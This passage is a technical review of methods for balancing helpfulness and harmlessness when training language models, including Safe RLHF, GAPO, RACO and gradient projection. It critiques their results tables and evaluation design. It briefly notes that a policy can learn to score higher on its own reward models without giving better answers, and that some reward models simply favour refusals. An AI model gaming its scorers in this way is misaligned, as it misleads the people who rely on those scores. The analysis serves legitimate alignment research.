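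Any shared gain has to come from the pairs whose labels agree. Let A be the part of the first helpfulness gradient that comes from these pairs, and D the part that comes from pairs whose labels disagree. At the start, when every z is zero, the helpfulness gradient is A + D and the harmlessness gradient is A − D. Their inner product is |A|² − |D|², so they conflict if D is longer than A. With equal weights, the D terms cancel and the model learns only from the pairs whose labels agree.

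### A limit on the harm score

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats harmlessness as a constraint. According to Li and colleagues, it trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then uses PPO-Lagrangian to maximise the reward while keeping the cost at or below zero.

Li and colleagues compared it with their method, GAPO (gradient-adaptive policy optimisation). They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness score in the table is the cost with its sign reversed, so higher is better in every column.

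| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Share of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Fast RL, a weighted sum with adaptive weights | 6.93 | 6.08 | 80% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82% |

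Safe RLHF hardly changed the harmlessness score, probably because the starting model already met the limit on average. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier fell quickly and left little pressure towards safety. They started it at 1 with a step size of 0.01, so under the simple update rule for multipliers, an average cost of −1.78 would bring it to zero in 57 updates.

Safe RLHF does not reward harmlessness beyond the limit, whereas the other joint methods keep optimizing for it, so the comparison is uneven. A stricter limit, such as a cost of −6, would have made it fairer.

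The last column also shows the weakness of limiting the average cost. The model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost below zero, but almost a third of its answers did not count as harmless.

### Why GAPO favours the longer gradient

GAPO divides each gradient by its length to the power p and then applies MGDA. If MGDA gives both objectives positive weight, the rescaled gradients have equal inner products with the update, so to first order each objective improves in proportion to its gradient's length to the power p. If the helpfulness gradient is three times as long as the harmlessness gradient, helpfulness improves three times as fast with p = 1 and nine times as fast with p = 2. Li and colleagues want this because they see a long gradient as a sign that an objective still needs improvement.

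A gradient can also be long just because the scorer uses a larger scale. Multiplying all harmlessness scores by 10 tilts the step towards harmlessness when p = 2, but does not change its direction when p = 1.

With two objectives and p = 1, GAPO scales the two gradients to equal length and adds them, because MGDA always gives two such gradients the same weight.

The experiments may not have used even this rule. The paper's main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, but an equation in the appendix applies them to the original losses. With p = 1 and two objectives, the appendix version is a plain average of the losses. With p = 2, it can make an objective worse, as it does for the second objective when the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), which give weights of about 0.77 and 0.23.

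The table does not include a plain average, which would have been an informative baseline. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested ordinary weighted rewards with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on helpfulness, but not 0.5, the setting closest to GAPO with p = 1. The best result in the table could therefore come from balancing gradient lengths, which well-chosen fixed weights might also do.

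GAPO also saves memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer. A full gradient for a seven-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and GAPO would otherwise need one for each objective. But the guarantee that both objectives improve then covers only changes to the last layer. In the rest of the network, the same weighting of the gradients can produce a step that harms one objective.

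### How reliable are the scores?

The same reward and cost models supplied the training signal and scored the answers in the table. A policy can learn to get higher scores from particular models without giving better answers, and testing with those same models would not reveal this. The table also doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

Results on a second test set make the scores harder to interpret. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic, GAPO with p = 1 scored 12.56 for helpfulness, while the model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44. If training had reached the Pareto front, a model that gives up some helpfulness for safety should not beat one trained only for helpfulness on that measure. Either the helpfulness-only model's training generalised poorly to the new prompts, or it stopped well short of the front.

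Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not used in the training, compare each model's answers with those of the starting model. They used 129 prompts to test helpfulness and 83 deliberately provocative prompts to test harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 did better than Safe RLHF and was competitive with each specialist on that specialist's objective. It also did much better than GAPO with p = 2, although the two had been close on the learned scores. These comparisons are better evidence than the table, but with 83 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points.

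A helpful-looking answer can be far from correct. In one published example, models were asked for the area of a 20-sided die. Most used a formula for a flat shape with 20 sides. Only the model trained using GAPO with p = 1 correctly treated the die as having 20 triangular faces, but it made an arithmetic error and gave 43.3 square inches for a die with one-inch edges, when the answer is about 8.7.

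### Letting the user choose the balance

A variant called P-GAPO adds the gradients after scaling each to length 1, with weights chosen by the user. It doesn't use MGDA, so it can make an objective worse. For example, when the cosine between the two gradients is −0.5, both objectives improve only if the weight on helpfulness is between 1/3 and 2/3. At a weight of 0.8, the step improves helpfulness but makes harmlessness worse.

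P-GAPO did better than ordinary weighted rewards in most cases at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Li and colleagues explain that at extreme weights, ordinary training concentrates on the main objective without having to balance the two. Both methods beat rewarded soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters.

These results suggest that normalising the gradients can help when the user wants a balanced model. They do not show that detecting or removing conflict helps, since P-GAPO does neither.

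### CAGrad on preference losses

RACO, short for reward-free alignment for conflicted objectives, combines DPO with CAGrad. Chen and colleagues designed it to respect weights that the user sets in advance. At each step, the program:

1. computes a DPO loss and its gradient g_i for each objective on a batch of comparisons;
2. forms the weighted gradient g_0 = w1g1 + w2g2 + …, where the weights w_i are the user's and add up to 1;
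3. finds the correction weights p_i that minimise g_p · g_0 + c|g_0||g_p|, where g_p = p1g1 + p2g2 + …, as in CAGrad;
4. replaces each p_i by w_i if it is larger than w_i;
5. adds up the gradients with these capped weights, rescales the result to length c|g_0|, adds it to g_0 and steps against the total.

The fourth step is new. Chen and colleagues argue that CAGrad can overcorrect when the user's weights are unequal, because it protects the objective that is doing worst, which may be the one the user cares about least. The cap is meant to stop the correction from giving any objective more importance than the user did.

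### When the cap changes nothing

The cap comes before the rescaling, so it can change only the direction of the correction. It has no effect when the whole correction falls on one objective.

Suppose the gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and c is 0.4. The weighted gradient g_0 is (3, 0.2). CAGrad puts all the correction weight on objective 2, so p is (0, 1). The cap reduces this to (0, 0.2), and the capped sum is 0.2 × (−1, 1). Rescaling it to length c|g_0|, which is about 1.20, gives (−0.85, 0.85), the same correction as without the cap.

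The final vector is (2.15, 1.05), which equals 0.8 times the first gradient plus 1.05 times the second. Objective 2 ends up with 57% of the total weight, although the user gave it 20%. The RACO paper acknowledges in its proof that the cap has no effect in this case. This contradicts the claim that the cap keeps every objective within its assigned importance.

If both correction weights are positive and differ from the user's, the cap turns the correction towards g_0. Chen and colleagues prove that with two objectives this gives a better guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss than CAGrad without the cap. But if the correction pointed exactly along g_0, the update would be (1 + c)g_0, which is just a longer weighted-sum step. The guarantee improves because the cap moves the update back towards the weighted-sum step.

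A small example in the paper shows how this harms the less important objective. It combines two preference losses whose labels disagree, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95.

| Method | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted sum, 1 step | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| CAGrad, 1 step | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| CAGrad with cap, 1 step | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
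| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with cap, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

CAGrad is the only method whose first step improves both losses. The capped version's first step raises loss 1 even more than the plain weighted sum's does. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss, so the capped version does not keep its early lead.

### Where RACO can stop

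Chen and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that RACO has the same kind of guarantee as CAGrad, namely that every limit point is a critical point of the user's weighted loss. Reaching such a point is also the goal of ordinary training on that loss. The guaranteed rate is again slower than for the weighted sum, with a bound on the squared weighted gradient that is 2.8 times as large at c = 0.8, the value used for the base models. Chen and colleagues note that their proof assumes exact gradients, while RACO trains on small batches. Noise affects both the gradients and the capped weights, and they do not analyse how these two effects interact.

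### RACO's results on safety

The safety experiments used 4-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of each on preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared RACO with an ordinary weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adjusts the weights during training.

RACO gave a better trade-off on all four language models, as scored by separate reward and cost models. These scorers were not used in training, which makes this a cleaner test than GAPO's. However, they come from the same research project as the preference labels, so they may share some of the labels' biases.

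GPT-5.1 then judged the answers, with instructions to put harmlessness before helpfulness. The table shows how often it preferred RACO's answer to each baseline's.

| Model | Weight on helpfulness 0.5 | Weight on helpfulness 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, instruction-tuned | 51% and 59% | 53% and 66% |
| Qwen 3, base | 64% and 49% | 54% and 54% |
| Gemma 3, instruction-tuned | 49% and 47% | 55% and 64% |
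| Gemma 3, base | 59% and 71% | 70% and 77% |

At a helpfulness weight of 0.2, RACO won 64% and 79% of comparisons on the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 58% and 43% on the base Qwen model, and 48% and 46% on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to how the judge scores responses. When harmlessness has a high weight, RACO loses a little harmlessness and gains a lot of helpfulness, but that gain counts for less in the judge's scoring.

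Every published win rate equals a whole or half number of wins out of 83. This suggests that the judge evaluated answers to the same 83 provocative prompts from Safe RLHF that GAPO's evaluation used. If so, a win rate has to differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Six of the 16 results in the table differ by at least that much, all in RACO's favour. The evidence is strongest for the base Gemma model and weak for the base Qwen model.

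The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues tuned c for each type of model and otherwise used the default training settings of a standard software library. Tuning the learning rate for the weighted sum could have narrowed the gap, as it did in the earlier tests on images and translation.

### Does the cap help in practice?

Chen and colleagues tested the cap by removing it on a different task, summarizing Reddit posts, where the objectives were quality and brevity. When these were weighted 0.8 and 0.2, CAGrad gave a large correction weight to the less important objective. Capping that correction improved the results on both objectives. The improvement was largest with this unequal weighting and small with equal weights, where the cap is less often active. They did not report the same comparison for helpfulness and harmlessness.

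The measure they used limits what we can learn about conflict from this experiment. For each objective, they averaged σ(x) over held-out pairs, where x is the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the other answer. When the two labels disagree on a pair, one objective gets σ(x) and the other gets σ(−x), which always add up to 1. The labels disagree on 60% of pairs in this dataset, so the sum of the two averages can rise only through the other 40%, where the longer summary is worse on both objectives.

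RACO improved both averages at unequal weights, while the baselines generally improved one and worsened the other. RACO must therefore have learned more from the pairs on which the labels agree, or lost less on them. This is useful, but a method that gave extra weight to agreeing pairs might achieve the same result without comparing gradients.

### Protecting safety during later training

Many developers take a model that is already safe and train it further for a particular job, which can unintentionally make it less safe. *OrthAlign* and *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, both from 2025, are among the papers that use projection to protect what the model has already learned.

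The basic defence works like GEM, but treats safety as the old task. It keeps some examples of safe behaviour, computes the gradient of a safety loss on them, and removes any part of the new task's gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient.

Curvature makes this protection imperfect. Suppose the two bowl-shaped losses from earlier stand for the new job and safety, and training starts at (1, 2), where the projected gradient is (2, 2). A step of size 0.1 against this gradient lowers the first loss from 2 to 1.3 but raises the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.52. The increase from each step is proportional to the square of the step size, so ten steps of size 0.01, each with a newly computed safety gradient, would cover about the same distance but raise the safety loss by about 0.002.

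Computing a new safety gradient at every step takes an extra backward pass. Storing a set of protected directions before the new training starts, and keeping every update at right angles to them, takes less computation. However, the directions that matter for safety change as the model changes, so the stored ones can become outdated. Either method protects only the kinds of behaviour that the safety examples represent.

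Projection can also have no effect. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to pick out and explain technical terms on shopping pages. The team included staff of the Chinese retailer JD.com. The objectives included completeness, accuracy and user interest, but not safety. The method ranks the objectives by priority and removes from each gradient the parts that lie along higher-priority gradients. The resulting directions are at right angles to each other and serve as axes.

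The program then finds the coordinates of the weighted sum of the original gradients along these axes and rebuilds the update from them. Because the axes span the same space as the gradients, this returns the same weighted sum. For example, the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 1) give the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The plain sum of the gradients is (3, 1), and so is the rebuilt update. Only the next step changes the update, by limiting each coordinate to a range that the program finds from the gradients for prompts with extra instructions about quality.

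Mao and colleagues report 94.1% completeness and 73.4% accuracy with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Both scores are higher than those of two standard methods that combine the rewards before computing a gradient. The projection cancels out, so any benefit from how the method treats gradients must come from the limits on the coordinates. The method also changes the rewards, which could explain part of the gain.

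### Is the conflict in the policy or in the scores?

If one reward model scores both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two objectives may already interfere with each other in that model. Changing the policy's gradients would then not fix the problem, because the score has lost information needed to train the policy.

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both, all from HH-RLHF. The models trained on both often did worse than those trained on only one. In one test, they preferred refusals to dangerous answers 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the models trained only on harmlessness.

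However, a specialist can do well on such a test by always preferring refusals. XSTest, another of the tests, includes both unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe. The table shows the share of correct choices for each kind of request.

| Reward model trained on | Should refuse | Should respond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
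| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Each specialist is close to chance overall, while the mixed models can tell many of the requests apart. Joint training lowers accuracy somewhat on each side, but the mixed models also learn a distinction that neither specialist learned. A mixed model scoring lower than a specialist is therefore weak evidence of interference.

Tanwar and Atanasova found more direct evidence inside the models. They identified the neurons that were most active for each objective and found that about half were shared between the two kinds of specialist, compared with the 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons that belonged to only one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

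They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tests, the two specialists' activity tended to push the results in opposite directions. The agreement score was −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tests the score was −0.04, which is close to no pattern. So some of the conflict is in the scorer, at least for small models and safety questions. But Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any policies, so their results don't show how much of the conflict would reach the language model.

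GAPO avoids this problem by using a separate scorer for each objective, and RACO avoids it by using no reward model. Any conflict they face comes from the preferences or from the way the policy learns. The Mistral results suggest that much of this conflict was avoidable. GAPO raised helpfulness from 2.33 to 7.48 and harmlessness from 1.78 to 7.92, so the starting model was far from the point where raising one score would mean lowering the other.

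A direct test would be to sample many answers to each prompt from one model and score them all for both objectives. If some answers score well on both, the scores are compatible on that prompt, and the model has not yet learned to give those answers reliably. If none do, either the scores conflict or the model cannot yet write such an answer. Answers written by people could help tell which.
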